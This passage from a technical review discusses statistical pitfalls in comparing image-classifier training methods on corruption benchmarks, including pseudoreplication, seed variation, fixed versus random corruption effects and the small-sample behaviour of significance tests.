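| a corruption type's mean over seeds | 4 | 0.19 | 2.84 | 0.07 |
| a seed's mean over corruption types | 3 | 0.60 | 0.92 | 0.45 |

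The test on the four corruption means does not account for seed variation, because a lucky seed raises all four means equally and adds nothing to the spread between them. We can use it to infer whether these trained networks would also differ on other corruption types. To infer what would happen if someone trained the networks again, we need the test on the three seed means.

### Pseudoreplication

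Ecologists call this kind of error pseudoreplication. *Pseudoreplication and the Design of Ecological Field Experiments* (Hurlbert, 1984) introduced the term for testing a treatment when the treatment has no replicates or the replicates are not independent. In one example, a researcher compares how fast maple leaves decay at two depths in a lake by putting eight bags of leaves at one spot 1 metre deep and eight at one spot 10 metres deep. A significant result shows only that the two spots differ, and two spots at the same depth might differ just as much.

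Hurlbert examined 176 field experiments and found pseudoreplication in 27% of them, or 48% of those that used statistical tests. A pooled corruption test most closely resembles what he called "sacrificial" pseudoreplication, where the experiment has true replicates but the analysis ignores them. In his invented example, researchers fence foxes out of two plots, leave two others open, and count male and female voles. The open plots have 63% and 56% males, and the fenced plots have 60% and 43%. Pooling the voles within each treatment gives a significant difference ($p < 0.05$), mostly because the plot with 43% males supplied 227 of the 303 voles. A t-test on the four plot percentages gives $p \approx 0.48$.

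Even Fisher made a similar mistake in a 1923 potato experiment. One half of the field received manure and the other half did not, but he tested the effect of manure as if that single division were replicated. According to Hurlbert, Fisher soon recognised the error.

Schank and Koehnle, in *Pseudoreplication is a pseudoproblem*, object that pseudoreplication became, with very little critical analysis, a criterion for accepting or rejecting papers. Correlated measurements are not a fault in themselves. Testing each network on 15 corruption types makes its average more precise, and a suitable model can use all 45 differences. Hurlbert also recommends taking several measurements per unit, as long as they don't add degrees of freedom to the test of the treatment.

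Some recent computing papers apply the same rule. *Can Neural Networks Learn by Experimenting on Themselves?* (2026) makes many interventions on each network but treats the seed as the unit of inference, explicitly to avoid pseudoreplication. *Phantom Gains* (2026) tests language models that train on their own answers on the same 175 problems for each of three seeds. One training method changed accuracy by +4.0, −2.8 and −1.0 percentage points across the three seeds. The paper reports this spread instead of a pooled p-value, on the grounds that three seeds are too few to justify pooling.

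Runs with different seeds can also be dependent if they start from the same pretrained model. Knopov and Shvai used 25 separately pretrained language models, each fine-tuned with five seeds. They kept one fine-tuning run per model, which gave them 25 independent runs instead of 125 clustered ones. Similarly, five fine-tuning runs from one downloaded image classifier can support a claim about fine-tuning that classifier, but they don't show how results vary across pretraining runs.

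### Clark's language-as-fixed-effect fallacy

The grid has two sources of variation, the seeds and the choice of test material. Psychologists who study language encountered the problem of test material decades ago. *Can We Count on LLMs?* (2024) describes two experimenters who test opposite hypotheses about whether people perform a task better on nouns or on verbs, each with a different sample of words. Both may find a significant result that holds only for the words they chose. In 1973 the psychologist Herbert Clark called this the language-as-fixed-effect fallacy.

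An effect is fixed if it applies only to the particular items tested, and random if those items stand for a larger population, in which case its variance adds to the uncertainty. In *Fixing the stimulus-as-fixed-effect fallacy in task fMRI*, Westfall, Nichols and Yarkoni (2017) quote the psychologist Edmund Coleman, who wrote that many studies of verbal behaviour "have little scientific point" if their conclusions apply only to the words used. Of the 100 brain-imaging experiments they reviewed, 63 clearly called for generalising beyond the pictures or words shown.

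Clark's remedy combines two tests. One averages over items and tests across people, giving a statistic $F_1$. The other averages over people and tests across items, giving $F_2$. The combined statistic is

$$\min F' = \frac{F_1F_2}{F_1+F_2}$$

For the grid of paired differences, seeds take the place of people, corruption types take the place of words, and each $F$ is the square of a $t$ statistic. The formula then amounts to adding the two squared standard errors. In the worked example, the standard errors are 0.60 across seeds and 0.54 across corruption types, which combine to 0.80. This is slightly higher than the correct value of 0.79 because it counts the remainder twice. In simulations for *More on the language-as-fixed-effect fallacy*, Forster and Dickinson found that either test alone could produce at least ten times its intended rate of false positives in extreme cases. The combined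 test could be very conservative when one source of variation was small.

Clark's nouns and verbs are different words, while both image classifiers are tested on the same corruptions. Pairing the results by corruption therefore removes differences in difficulty, such as noise being harder than brightness. The gain can still vary from one corruption to another, and $\sigma_C$ measures only this variation. It can be large enough that the gain is positive on some corruptions and negative on others. *Adversarial Examples Are a Natural Consequence of Test Error in Noise* (2019) found that training on images with added Gaussian noise significantly reduced accuracy on severe fog and contrast corruptions.

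In the worked example, adding seeds makes this problem worse. For a claim about corruptions in general, ignoring corruption effects makes $t$ 1.3 times too large with three seeds and 1.9 times too large with ten. Westfall and colleagues similarly expected test statistics in brain imaging to be inflated more in studies with more participants and less in studies with more stimuli. In most of the data sets they reanalysed, the usual method had inflated the test statistics by 50% to 200%.

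### Are benchmark corruptions a sample of anything?

The term $\sigma_C^2/C$ assumes that the corruption types are independent draws from some population. Hendrycks and Dietterich chose the 15 types in ImageNet-C for variety, not at random, and the types fall into groups of similar corruptions.

Laugros, Caplier and Ospici (2021), in *Using Synthetic Corruptions to Measure Robustness to Natural Distribution Shifts*, measured such resemblance for 40 corruption types. They define two types as overlapping if training on either one makes a network robust to the other. They sorted the types into six categories by their patterns of overlap, then tested 21 existing models on all 40. Scores on two types from the same category had an average correlation of 0.67 across models, compared with 0.10 for types from different categories. Measuring how strongly scores on different corruption types vary together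 when one method is retrained would require many training runs of that method.

If corruption effects within a group are correlated, the 15 types carry less information than the formula assumes. With groups of three, four, four and four types and an assumed correlation of 0.5 within each group, the 15 types are equivalent to about six independent ones. The standard error for corruptions in general then rises from 0.79 to about 1.0. Severities add even less information, since fog at severity 3 is nearly the same test as fog at severity 4. Pooling all severities would give 225 observations, but they would still come from only three pairs of networks.

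The choice of corruption types also affects what the average measures. Laugros and colleagues built thousands of small benchmarks and checked how well their scores correlated with robustness to natural image changes. For ObjectNet, a set of photographs with unusual backgrounds and rotated objects, the average correlation was 0.695 when a benchmark's six corruptions came from two categories and 0.757 when each came from a different category.

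Training can create a further dependence. Researchers usually exclude the benchmark's corruptions from training, but other alterations to the training images can look much the same. In *On Interaction Between Augmentations and Corruptions in Natural Corruption Robustness*, Mintun, Kirillov and Xie (2021) point out that overlaying shifted copies of a picture resembles motion blur, although neither operation contains the other. They trained networks with all 512 combinations of nine simple alterations. For each corruption type, they used features from a trained network to measure the distance between the average corrupted image and the most similar training alteration. The rank correlation between this distance and the error was above 0.6 on 12 of the 15 types, so networks tended to do better on corruptions that resembled something in training.

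They also built ImageNet-C̄, the deliberately dissimilar benchmark. They chose its ten corruption types from 30 candidates and adjusted the severities so that ordinary training gave about the same error on both benchmarks. The table shows how many points lower the error was with three augmentation methods than with ordinary training, averaged over five runs per method.

| Method | ImageNet-C | ImageNet-C̄ | ImageNet-C̄ without two types |
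|---|---|---|---|
| AutoAugment | 3.1 | 2.0 | 0.1 |
| Patch Gaussian | 8.8 | 1.1 | 0.2 |
| AugMix | 8.9 | 5.3 | 3.1 |

Patch Gaussian, which adds noise to square patches of the training images, ties with AugMix on ImageNet-C, but its gain on the new corruption types is only an eighth as large. Seed variation cannot explain this drop, since the standard deviations between runs were at most 0.7 points. In the last column, which excludes a noise type and a checkerboard pattern, two of the gains almost vanish.

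AugMix gains 5.3 points on ImageNet-C̄, but the strength of the evidence depends on whether seeds or corruption types count as independent. The standard deviation between runs was 0.2 points for each method, so the gain has a standard error across seeds of about 0.13 and is clear for these ten types. The gains on individual types range from −1.3 to 25.4 points, and the standard error across types is 2.6. A t-test across types gives a p-value of about 0.07, and a sign-flip test gives 0.025. The p-values differ because one noise type accounts for almost half of the total gain, and that skew makes both doubtful.

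### Fixed or random corruptions

The argument for treating corruption types as random is that people usually want a classifier to cope with kinds of damage beyond the 15 image filters in a benchmark. *The generalizability crisis* makes the same argument about psychology, where researchers routinely treat participants as random but seldom do the same for stimuli, tasks or research sites, even when they clearly intend to generalise over them. A paper with "more robust to image corruption" in its title likewise makes a claim that extends beyond the corruptions it tested.

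The argument for treating corruptions as fixed is that the random-effects formula requires a population of corruptions and a fair sample from it, and the benchmark has neither. Researchers have also spent years developing methods while watching their scores on these same 15 types. If this has favoured methods suited to those types, an average gain such as Patch Gaussian's 8.8 points overestimates the gain on other corruptions, and a wider interval doesn't correct that bias.

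It is therefore better to test the benchmark average with corruptions fixed and to limit the claim to those corruptions. A more general claim needs evidence from other corruption types. Mintun and colleagues compare training alterations to a training set and corruption types to a test set with only 15 members, and conclude that a held-out set of corruptions seems necessary. They consider the four extra types in ImageNet-C too similar to the other 15 to serve as that set.

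Researchers with a large library of corruptions could instead draw a new set for each seed. Westfall and colleagues note that the standard analysis is correct when every participant sees different stimuli, because a test across participants then includes the variation between stimuli. In the worked example, drawing 15 new types for each of three seeds lowers the standard error for corruptions in general from 0.79 to 0.67. A t-test on the seed means is then enough, though the claim still extends only to corruptions in the library.

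### Analyses that keep seeds together

For a fixed list of corruptions, the simplest valid analysis is the overall test described earlier, applied to the $S$ seed averages. Each average has variance $\sigma_S^2 + \sigma_{CS}^2/C$, so dividing their observed variance by $S$ gives the correct squared standard error without estimating each component separately. *How to Do Statistical Evaluations in ECE/CS Papers* recommends the same procedure for computing experiments in general, with at least ten seeds as a practical minimum. Hurlbert also considers analyzing one mean per experimental unit the least error-prone approach, and adds that more elaborate analyses are no better at detecting a treatment effect.

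A mixed-effects model fits the equation for $d_{cs}$ directly and estimates the variance of each random effect. It can include random effects for both seeds and corruption types, and it handles missing cells better, such as when some networks lack results for some types. The standard introduction is Baayen, Davidson and Bates (2008), *Mixed-effects modeling with crossed random effects for subjects and items*. According to the tutorial *How to Run Linear Mixed Effects Analysis for Pairwise Comparisons?*, the real advantage of these models over simple tests is in studies that generalise to new stimuli as well as new participants.

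Such a model can't estimate $\sigma_S$ well from only three seeds. The estimate can even be zero, in which case the model treats cells from the same seed as independent, apart from any corruption effects. A zero estimate occurs in about 6% of experiments in the worked example, and in about 40% if the seed effects have a quarter of the remainder's standard deviation. Some software also compares the estimated gain divided by its standard error with a normal distribution. With corruptions fixed and a complete grid, the correct distribution is Student's t with $S-1$ degrees of freedom. The normal threshold of 1.96 produces about 19% false positives with three seeds and 12% with five. The t threshold gives the same result as the t-test on seed means if the estimate of $\sigma_S$ is above zero.

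A Bayesian hierarchical model gives each standard deviation a prior distribution, which describes its plausible values before the experiment. The prior keeps the estimated seed variance from being exactly zero and lets researchers use information from earlier retraining experiments. But with three seeds, the width of the interval depends heavily on the prior, so researchers should report results under several reasonable priors. The number of corruption types also matters. Westfall and colleagues simulated data with no stimulus variation, and with only 16 stimuli their Bayesian model still gave standardised effects about 18% smaller than the standard analysis.

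A bootstrap can also preserve the structure of the grid if it resamples whole seeds. It draws $S$ columns with replacement, keeps all the corruption types in each column together, and recomputes the average gain. Resampling single cells would repeat the error of the pooled test. Even with whole columns, three seeds allow only ten different resamples, and the bootstrap standard error tends to be too small because it is $\sqrt{2/3}$ times the usual one, or about 18% smaller.

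### When there is only one trained network per method

Large networks can take too much compute to retrain, and some comparisons rely on a single downloaded model for each method. Mintun and colleagues used single downloaded models for three of their augmentation methods and could not give standard deviations for them. With $S=1$, the grid has one column and no information about seed effects, so the test photographs are the only independent units left.

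McNemar's test compares two classifiers on the same images. It ignores images that both get right or both get wrong and counts the rest, with $n_{10}$ for those that only the new network gets right and $n_{01}$ for those that only the baseline gets right. If the two networks are equally accurate, each of these images is equally likely to favour either one, so

$$\chi^2 = \frac{(n_{10}-n_{01})^2}{n_{10}+n_{01}}$$

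approximately follows a chi-squared distribution with one degree of freedom. Suppose that on 10,000 foggy images, 420 favour the new network and 340 favour the baseline. The new network is 0.8 points more accurate, $\chi^2$ is 8.4 and the p-value is 0.004. *Measuring Behavioural Signatures of Large Language Models through Psychometric Profiling* (2026) uses tests of this type to see whether language models leave the same questionnaire items unanswered in Chinese and in English.

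McNemar's test on the whole of CIFAR-10-C would treat 750,000 images as independent, although each of the 10,000 photographs appears 75 times. This is pseudoreplication again, with photographs in place of seeds. If the 75 results for a photograph had an average correlation of only 0.1, the standard error would be 2.9 times too small. Averaging the difference over each photograph's 75 versions and testing the resulting 10,000 numbers avoids this problem. So does a bootstrap that resamples photographs and keeps all 75 versions of each together. The bootstrap also works for mCE, where the reference model's errors can be recomputed for every resample.

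These tests suit someone choosing between two finished networks. For a claim about training methods, they have the same flaw as the leaf bags. Suppose that seeds shift a network's true accuracy on fog with a standard deviation of 0.3 points, and that two networks trained by the same method with different seeds disagree on as many images as in the example. They would differ significantly in about 28% of comparisons. With 50,000 photographs instead of 10,000, the figure would be about 58%, because smaller differences are detectable with a larger test set. Hurlbert shows the same effect with beetles in two halves of a field, where taking more samples from each half makes a useless herbicide more likely to appear effective.

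Hurlbert accepts unreplicated experiments, which may be the only option for a whole lake or river, but objects to adding a significance test that makes the conclusion look more rigorous than it is. With one network per method, a paper can report an image-level interval for the difference between those two networks, but it has only one observation of the difference between the methods.

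## Simulations in which the true answer is known

Researchers can use simulations to measure how often a significance test is wrong because they set the true gain themselves, whereas in published results it is unknown. To measure the false positive rate, a program draws scores for two methods with the same true average, applies the test, and repeats this thousands of times. About 5% of the p-values should fall below 0.05. To measure power, the program repeats the process with a known gain added to one method's scores and again finds the share of p-values below 0.05.

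Simulations with a known true answer are as old as the t-test. Gosset checked his formula by randomly dividing body measurements of 3,000 criminals into 750 samples of four (de Winter, 2013, *Using the Student's t-test with extremely small sample sizes*). An estimated rate of 5% has a standard error of 0.7 percentage points after 1,000 repetitions and 0.07 after 100,000, so chance has little effect on the results, much less than the choice of distributions.

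### Normal, skewed and two-peaked scores

Colas and colleagues simulated comparisons of reinforcement learning algorithms by drawing scores from a normal distribution, a lognormal distribution with a long tail of high values, and a two-peaked, equal mixture of two normal distributions. They gave each distribution a standard deviation (SD) of one, and in some comparisons doubled it for one algorithm. They also trained two real algorithms, Soft Actor-Critic (SAC) and Twin-Delayed DDPG (TD3), 192 times each on a simulated running task and drew small samples from those scores.

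Each false positive rate comes from 1,000 simulated experiments with the same number of independent runs per algorithm. The six tests, all unpaired, were the ordinary t-test, Welch's t-test, the Mann–Whitney test, a t-test on ranks, a bootstrap interval, and a permutation test, which reassigns the runs to the two algorithms at random.

The bootstrap did badly whatever the distribution, and Colas and colleagues advise against it below 50 runs per algorithm.

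They also advise against the permutation test with fewer than ten runs, but the problem seems to lie in their version of the test. With three runs per method, an exact permutation test has the same smallest p-value as the Mann–Whitney test, 0.1, so it can never reject at 0.05. Their version detected a gain of half an SD in 12% of such experiments, apparently because it counts the most extreme division of the runs as significant. That division or its mirror image comes up 10% of the time by chance. The t-test on ranks has the same fault, since its p-value is 0.021 when all three runs of one method beat all three of the other. De Winter measured a false positive rate of 9.9% for it.

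The two t-tests on the scores themselves were the most reliable. Their false positive rates were slightly too high for two-peaked scores with fewer than ten runs, and rose to about 10% in some comparisons with a skewed distribution, even in large samples. Colas and colleagues recommend Welch's test, with a threshold of 0.01 instead of 0.05 when the shape of the distributions is uncertain. With the real SAC and TD3 scores, they note only a small rise in false positives for the t-test on ranks.

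### Two, three and five runs

De Winter focused on samples of five or fewer and repeated each simulated experiment 100,000 times. A paired t-test is the same calculation as the table's one-sample t-test applied to the differences between pairs.

| Scores | Runs per method | One-sample t-test | Two-sample t-test | Welch's t-test |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Normal | 2 | 4.9% | 4.9% | 2.3% |
| Normal | 3 | 5.0% | 5.0% | 3.5% |
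| Normal | 5 | 5.0% | 4.9% | 4.4% |
| Normal, one SD four times the other | 3 | – | 8.3% | 5.5% |
| Lognormal | 3 | 15.3% | 3.4% | 2.0% |

The t-test works as intended on normal data, even with two runs. With lognormal data, the one-sample test's false positive rate is three times the intended rate, and it falls only to 13.9% with 15 observations. The two-sample test doesn't have this problem because both samples have the same skew, which cancels in the difference.

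For paired seeds, the 15.3% is therefore a reason to be wary of skewed differences between the two methods' scores, rather than of skewed scores themselves. The differences can be skewed when only one of the methods occasionally trains badly.

Unequal numbers of runs can cause more false positives. With five runs of a stable method and two runs of a method whose SD was four times as large, the ordinary t-test gave 27% false positives and Welch's test gave 10%. The ordinary test estimates a common SD mostly from the five stable runs, but most of the error in the difference comes from the other two. The same problem arises when a paper compares five runs of its own method with two runs of an erratic baseline.

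De Winter sees no fundamental objection to a t-test with two observations per group, but Colas and colleagues conclude that t-tests with fewer than five runs usually give too many false positives. De Winter's conclusion rests mainly on normal data, while theirs rests on a wider range of distributions. They also disagree about Welch's test, which de Winter generally advises against because it loses power. With three runs per method and a true gain of two SDs, Welch's test detects the gain 37% of the time, compared with 46% for the ordinary t-test. Colas and colleagues report almost the same figures, so the dispute is about how often two methods differ in variability. With five runs, the loss is only two percentage points, which seems worth accepting for protection against unequal SDs.

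Low power also makes a significant result less believable. Suppose half of all new methods are truly better by one SD and the other half have no effect. With two runs per method, the power is 9.5%, and de Winter calculates that only 65% of significant results reflect a real gain, compared with 95% for 100 runs. The same calculation gives 76% for three runs and 85% for five.

### How many runs a gain takes

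Colas and colleagues estimate that 80% power requires about 100 runs per algorithm for a true difference of half an SD, 20 for one SD, and 5 to 10 for two SDs. The earlier formula for normal scores gives 64, 17 and 5. The estimates differ at half an SD because they simulated 50 runs, where Welch's test had 69% power, and 100, where it had 94%, but nothing in between.

The number of paired seeds needed to detect a gain depends partly on the correlation between runs that share a seed. If these runs are uncorrelated, detecting a gain of one standard deviation in score takes about 18 pairs, close to the 17 runs per method needed without pairing. If the correlation is 0.5, about 10 pairs are enough.

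### Why the simulations disagree about rank tests

The shape of the distributions hardly affected the power of Welch's test but greatly affected that of the Mann–Whitney test. The table shows how often each test detected a gain of one SD with 20 runs per algorithm. The gain is a shift in the mean for Welch's test and in the median for the Mann–Whitney test.

| Distributions | Welch's t-test | Mann–Whitney test |
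|---|---|---|
| Both normal | 86% | 86% |
| Both two-peaked | 87% | 81% |
| Both lognormal | 86% | 98% |
| Both two-peaked, one SD twice the other | 86% | 63% |
| Lognormal and two-peaked, one SD twice the other | 85% | 30% |
| Real SAC and TD3 scores | 88% | 89% |

Rank tests gain power when both methods' results have the same skew. But when Colas and colleagues compared a lognormal distribution with a symmetric one, the Mann–Whitney test had a very high false positive rate, which rose with more runs.

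These rejections are errors if the question is whether the medians differ, but correct if it is which method wins more often. Colas and colleagues gave the two distributions the same median, but the Mann–Whitney test responds to how often a run of one method beats a run of the other. If we shift de Winter's lognormal distribution to a median of zero, a draw from it exceeds a draw from a standard normal distribution about 56% of the time, because its long upper tail lies above nearly all normal draws and it has no matching lower tail. The test detects this difference from 50% more often as the number of runs grows. The Wilcoxon signed-rank test behaves the same way when paired differences are skewed.

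Rank tests may do better on the real scores than Colas and colleagues realised. SAC's advantage over TD3 was 0.93 SDs in the mean and 0.80 in the median. Colas and colleagues report that tests of means needed 10 to 15 runs for 80% power and tests of medians needed 15 to 20. But two column headings in their table of these results are probably swapped. The column headed "t-test" shows zero power with two and three runs, which is typical of the Mann–Whitney test, and the column headed "Mann–Whitney" closely follows the permutation test on means. If the headings are swapped, the rank tests needed fewer runs.

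Demšar's evidence for the Wilcoxon test comes from real data sets instead of artificial scores. He measured the accuracy of seven classifiers on 40 data sets, then repeatedly drew ten data sets and tested whether two of the classifiers differed. To create differences of varying size, he made the draw favour one classifier. If $d_i$ is its advantage on data set $i$, the chance of drawing that data set was proportional to

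$$\frac{1}{1+e^{-k d_i}}$$

With $k=0$, every data set is equally likely to be chosen. With $k=15$, a data set where the favoured classifier is ten percentage points better is about 4.5 times as likely to be chosen as one where it is ten points worse. This bias simulates a researcher who picks problems that suit a new method. The table gives the share of 1,000 draws at $k=15$ in which each test found a significant difference.

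| Comparison | Paired t-test | Wilcoxon test | Sign test |
|---|---|---|---|
| C4.5 and a tuned version of it | 15% | 52% | 16% |
| C4.5 and naive Bayes, a simple probabilistic classifier | 18% | 66% | 17% |
| Naive Bayes and a nearest-neighbour classifier | 0.2% | 10% | 0.1% |
| Average over all 21 pairs | 36% | 63% | 31% |

The Wilcoxon test rejected more often than the t-test for every pair. Demšar also measured consistency, meaning how often two draws lead to the same decision. The Wilcoxon test often scored worst on this measure, but the measure gives a low score to any test that rejects about half the time and would give a perfect score to a test that never rejected. When Demšar measured the variation in the p-values instead, the Wilcoxon test was the most consistent.

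The Wilcoxon test's higher rejection rate is an advantage only if the rejections are correct. Demšar deliberately did not count correct and incorrect answers because, in his view, the tests compare classifiers in different respects, so the correct answer depends partly on the choice of test. He reads the t-test's low rejection rate as a sign that its assumptions fail on real collections of data sets. A few very large differences would inflate the t-test's standard error, which could explain the low rate. But the Wilcoxon test can also reject when a skewed set of differences averages zero, as in Urbano's simulations, and a count of rejections can't distinguish between these explanations. For a claim about an average such as mCE, Demšar's experiment is weak evidence in favour of the Wilcoxon test.

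### One run, an average, or a count of wins

Many papers use no statistical test and just compare one run of each method, or two averages. Bouthillier and colleagues simulated the error rates of these comparisons, using variances they had measured on five real tasks, including CIFAR-10 classification. They trained 200 networks for each source of randomness in training, holding the other sources fixed, and repeated each kind of hyperparameter search 20 times. Resampling the data caused the most variance. Changing the initial weights generally caused less than half as much, and the order of the training images and the hyperparameter search each caused about as much as the initial weights.

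If $k$ runs share one choice of hyperparameters, their scores are correlated. With $V$ for the variance of one score and $\rho$ for the average correlation, the variance of their average is

$$\frac{V}{k}+\frac{k-1}{k}\,\rho V$$

More runs shrink the first term but not the second. When Bouthillier and colleagues changed only the initial weights, even many runs gave an estimate that was at best about as precise as one from two complete repetitions with new data splits and hyperparameter searches. Randomising everything except the hyperparameters gave much more precise estimates on most tasks, and 100 such runs took 21 hours, compared with 1,070 hours when each run had its own hyperparameter search.

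The simulation draws scores from normal distributions with the measured variances and compares three rules. Under two of them, a method wins when the difference exceeds a fixed threshold of about two SDs, which matches the average improvement in published results. The third rule, proposed in the same paper, uses the "probability of outperforming", the chance that a run of method A scores higher than a run of method B. It counts a difference as meaningful if this probability is at least 0.75, a threshold that worked well across the paper's five tasks.

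| Rule | False positives | Meaningful differences missed |
|---|---|---|
| One run per method, fixed threshold | about 10% | about 75% |
| Average of 50 runs, fixed threshold | under 5% | about 90% |
| Probability of outperforming, 50 runs | about 5% | about 30% |

Comparing averages did poorly because the threshold was fixed, as Bouthillier and colleagues point out. For independent normal scores, a probability of 0.75 corresponds to a difference of 0.95 SDs. Averaging 50 runs measures this difference to within about 0.2 SDs, but the difference is still below the threshold of two SDs, so it isn't counted. A t-test on the same runs would almost always detect it.

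To apply their criterion, researchers compute the share of pairs in which A wins and a bootstrap interval for that share. They declare A better if the lower end of the interval is above 0.5 and the upper end is above 0.75. The second condition only requires that the data do not rule out 0.75, so an observed share of 0.69 (20 wins in 29 pairs) passes.

Bouthillier and colleagues recommend 29 runs per method, which should be enough to detect, in 95% of experiments, a true probability of 0.75 that A beats B. They get that number from a formula for the Mann–Whitney test, which compares every run of A with every run of B. Counting wins only within pairs uses less information, so with 29 pairs the criterion detects a probability of 0.75 about 83% of the time. The criterion is also unsafe with very few seeds. Three wins in three pairs satisfy it, and A will win all three in one experiment out of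 eight even when the two methods are equally good.

The numbers of runs agree fairly well despite the different criteria. A probability of 0.75 corresponds to a difference of about one SD, for which Colas and colleagues recommend about 20 runs at 80% power. At 95% power, a t-test requires about 29 runs.

### Ignoring the shared seed

So far every simulated run has contributed one score, but a corruption benchmark gives 15 or more scores per run. Neuroscientists get data with the same structure when they record many cells from each animal. *Multilevel analysis quantifies variation in the experimental effect while optimizing power* reports simulations in which both experimental conditions occur within each cluster of measurements, much as two methods can share a seed. If the effect varied between clusters, even slightly, a test that ignored the clusters gave too many false positives. If clusters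 differed only in their overall level, ignoring them could instead reduce power. In the grid of paired differences, a seed's effect cancels out if it helps both methods equally, so the risk of false positives comes from gains that vary from seed to seed.

To calculate the size of the inflation, suppose the true average gain is zero for every corruption type and the seed effect accounts for a share $r$ of the variance of the paired differences. With $C$ corruption types, the true variance of the average is $1+(C-1)r$ times what a pooled test assumes. With many seeds, the false positive rates are as follows.

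| Share of variance from the seed effect | 15 differences per seed | 75 differences per seed |
|---|---|---|
| 1% | 7% | 14% |
| 5% | 13% | 37% |
| 10% | 21% | 50% |
| 50% | 49% | 75% |

A seed effect of 5% would be hard to notice in a results table, yet it raises the false positive rate from 5% to 13%. Adding seeds does not help, because the same error in the pooled test applies to each seed.

Simulations also support testing seed averages. McNabb and Murayama (2021), in *Unnecessary reliance on multilevel modelling to analyse nested data in neuroscience*, found that a t-test on the cluster averages is equivalent to a mixed-effects model when all clusters have the same size, as they do in a complete corruption grid.

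### How far the chosen distributions decide the result

Demšar considered artificial data of little use for judging tests. Statistical theory predicts that a t-test on a small sample fails if the data are far enough from normal, so anyone can make it fail by choosing a suitable distribution. Theory can't settle whether real scores are close enough to normal for the test to work.

The real scores in these studies are fairly reassuring. Bouthillier and colleagues found nearly normal distributions on four of their five tasks, including CIFAR-10. The fifth task had such a small test set that only a limited number of scores were possible, but the distribution was roughly symmetric. The SAC and TD3 scores also caused few problems for t-tests.

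However, none of these are scores on corrupted images. Each distribution also describes a single method, whereas a paired test depends on how one method's gains over another are distributed.

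## Experiments that retrain the same network many times

The number of seeds a comparison needs depends on how much scores vary between seeds, and simulating a comparison requires assuming a value for this variation. Several groups have measured it by training one network dozens or thousands of times, changing only the seed. The spread they found on clean images poorly predicts the spread on corrupted images.

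### Fifty networks and four corruption types

D'Amour, Heller and colleagues (2020), in *Underspecification Presents Challenges for Credibility in Modern Machine Learning*, trained 50 copies of ResNet-50 on ImageNet with different seeds. Accuracy on clean images barely varied between copies, with a mean of 75.9% and an SD of 0.1 points. The researchers then tested every copy on several ImageNet-C corruption types at severity 5. They also fine-tuned 30 copies of BiT, a larger network, from the same set of weights pretrained on about 300 million images.

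The table gives accuracy and SD in percentage points. The "seeds" columns give estimates, from the earlier power formula, of how many unpaired runs per method are needed to detect a one-point gain with 80% power.

| Images | ResNet-50 accuracy | SD | Seeds | BiT accuracy | SD | Seeds |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Clean | 75.9 | 0.1 | 2 | 86.2 | 0.1 | 2 |
| Brightness | 60.7 | 0.3 | 3 | 72.3 | 0.2 | 3 |
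| Motion blur | 10.0 | 0.7 | 9 | 51.5 | 0.8 | 11 |
| Contrast | 9.1 | 0.8 | 11 | 46.2 | 1.9 | 58 |
| Pixelate | 19.7 | 2.4 | 91 | 55.5 | 0.8 | 11 |

For ResNet-50, detecting a one-point gain takes three seeds per method on brightness and about 90 on pixelate. With five seeds per method, the power on pixelate would be about 9%. Someone who planned the experiment from the SD on clean images would not expect this.

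BiT is much more accurate than ResNet-50 on all four corruption types, but its SD is a third of ResNet-50's on pixelate and more than twice as large on contrast. It is therefore risky to plan an experiment on one network using an SD measured on another. All 30 copies of BiT share the same pretraining, so their SDs leave out any variation from it. The copies also use three ways of initialising the weights, with ten runs each, so not all of the spread comes from the seed.

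Most papers average over five severities, and the spread of that average may be smaller than at severity 5.

### Whether corruption types rise and fall together

A pooled test is safe only if the seed effect shared by all corruption types is negligible. D'Amour and colleagues found only weak correlations between their networks' scores on different corruption types, and every 95% interval included zero. But 50 networks are too few to measure a weak correlation precisely. Even an observed correlation of zero would have an interval from −0.28 to 0.28, and a true correlation of just 0.1 would quadruple the pooled test's false positive rate. The corruption types they tested are also fairly different from one another, and scores on the three kinds of noise may well be more strongly correlated.

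The overall average varies less between seeds when the corruption types are only weakly correlated. If the four types in the table were uncorrelated, ResNet-50's average over them would have an SD of 0.66 points, compared with 1.05 if they were perfectly correlated. Detecting a one-point gain in the average would take eight seeds per method in the first case and 18 in the second. Even with uncorrelated types, pixelate would account for 83% of the average's variance, so one unstable corruption type can determine how many seeds a whole benchmark needs.

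The average over a full benchmark can vary more than the results above suggest. Yang and colleagues used their own method to train a ResNet-18 with eight seeds. Clean accuracy ranged from 68.2% to 68.5%, and average accuracy on ImageNet-C from 34.2% to 37.6%. They describe the variance as minimal, but the SD on ImageNet-C is 1.0 points, seven times the clean SD. If the 15 corruption types were uncorrelated and had SDs like those of the ResNet-50 above, their average would have an SD of only about 0.3 points. The comparison is rough because the networks and severities differ and one exceptional run accounts for half of the 1.0-point SD. Still, it suggests that averaging over corruption types does not remove all of the variation between seeds.

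### Why clean accuracy varies at all

In *torch.manual_seed(3407) is all you need*, Picard (2021) trained a network on CIFAR-10 with 10,000 different seeds. Across these short runs, the SD was only 0.23 points, but the best and worst differed by 1.82 points. Picard also fine-tuned three pretrained networks on ImageNet with 50 seeds each and found SDs of about 0.1 points and gaps of up to half a point. Picard concluded that some seeds are intrinsically better than others, and warned that thousands of conference submissions a year, each preceded by many trial runs, may amount to an unintended search for lucky seeds.

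Jordan tested whether lucky seeds really produce better networks, using 60,000 runs at each of four training lengths. He split the CIFAR-10 test set into two halves of 5,000 images and checked whether networks that did well on one half also did well on the other. After 64 epochs (passes through the training data), the top quarter of networks on the first half beat the average on the second half by only 0.02 points, and the single best network on the first half was no better than average on the second.

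The explanation is that fully trained networks make nearly independent errors. Each test image behaves like a biased coin that every new training run tosses again. In one of Jordan's examples, 36.2% of networks classified one image correctly and 60.7% another. If the errors were independent, 21.97% would get both right, and the observed figure was 21.83%. Let $q_i$ be the share of runs that classify image $i$ correctly and $N$ the number of test images. With independent errors, the variance of test accuracy between runs is

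$$\frac{1}{N^2}\sum_{i=1}^{N} q_i(1-q_i)$$

For the 64-epoch networks, this predicts an SD of 0.145 points, and Jordan observed 0.149. Based on the excess variance, the estimated SD between networks on an unlimited supply of new images of the same kind is just 0.033 points. Nearly all of the spread on clean images therefore comes from testing on only 10,000 of them.

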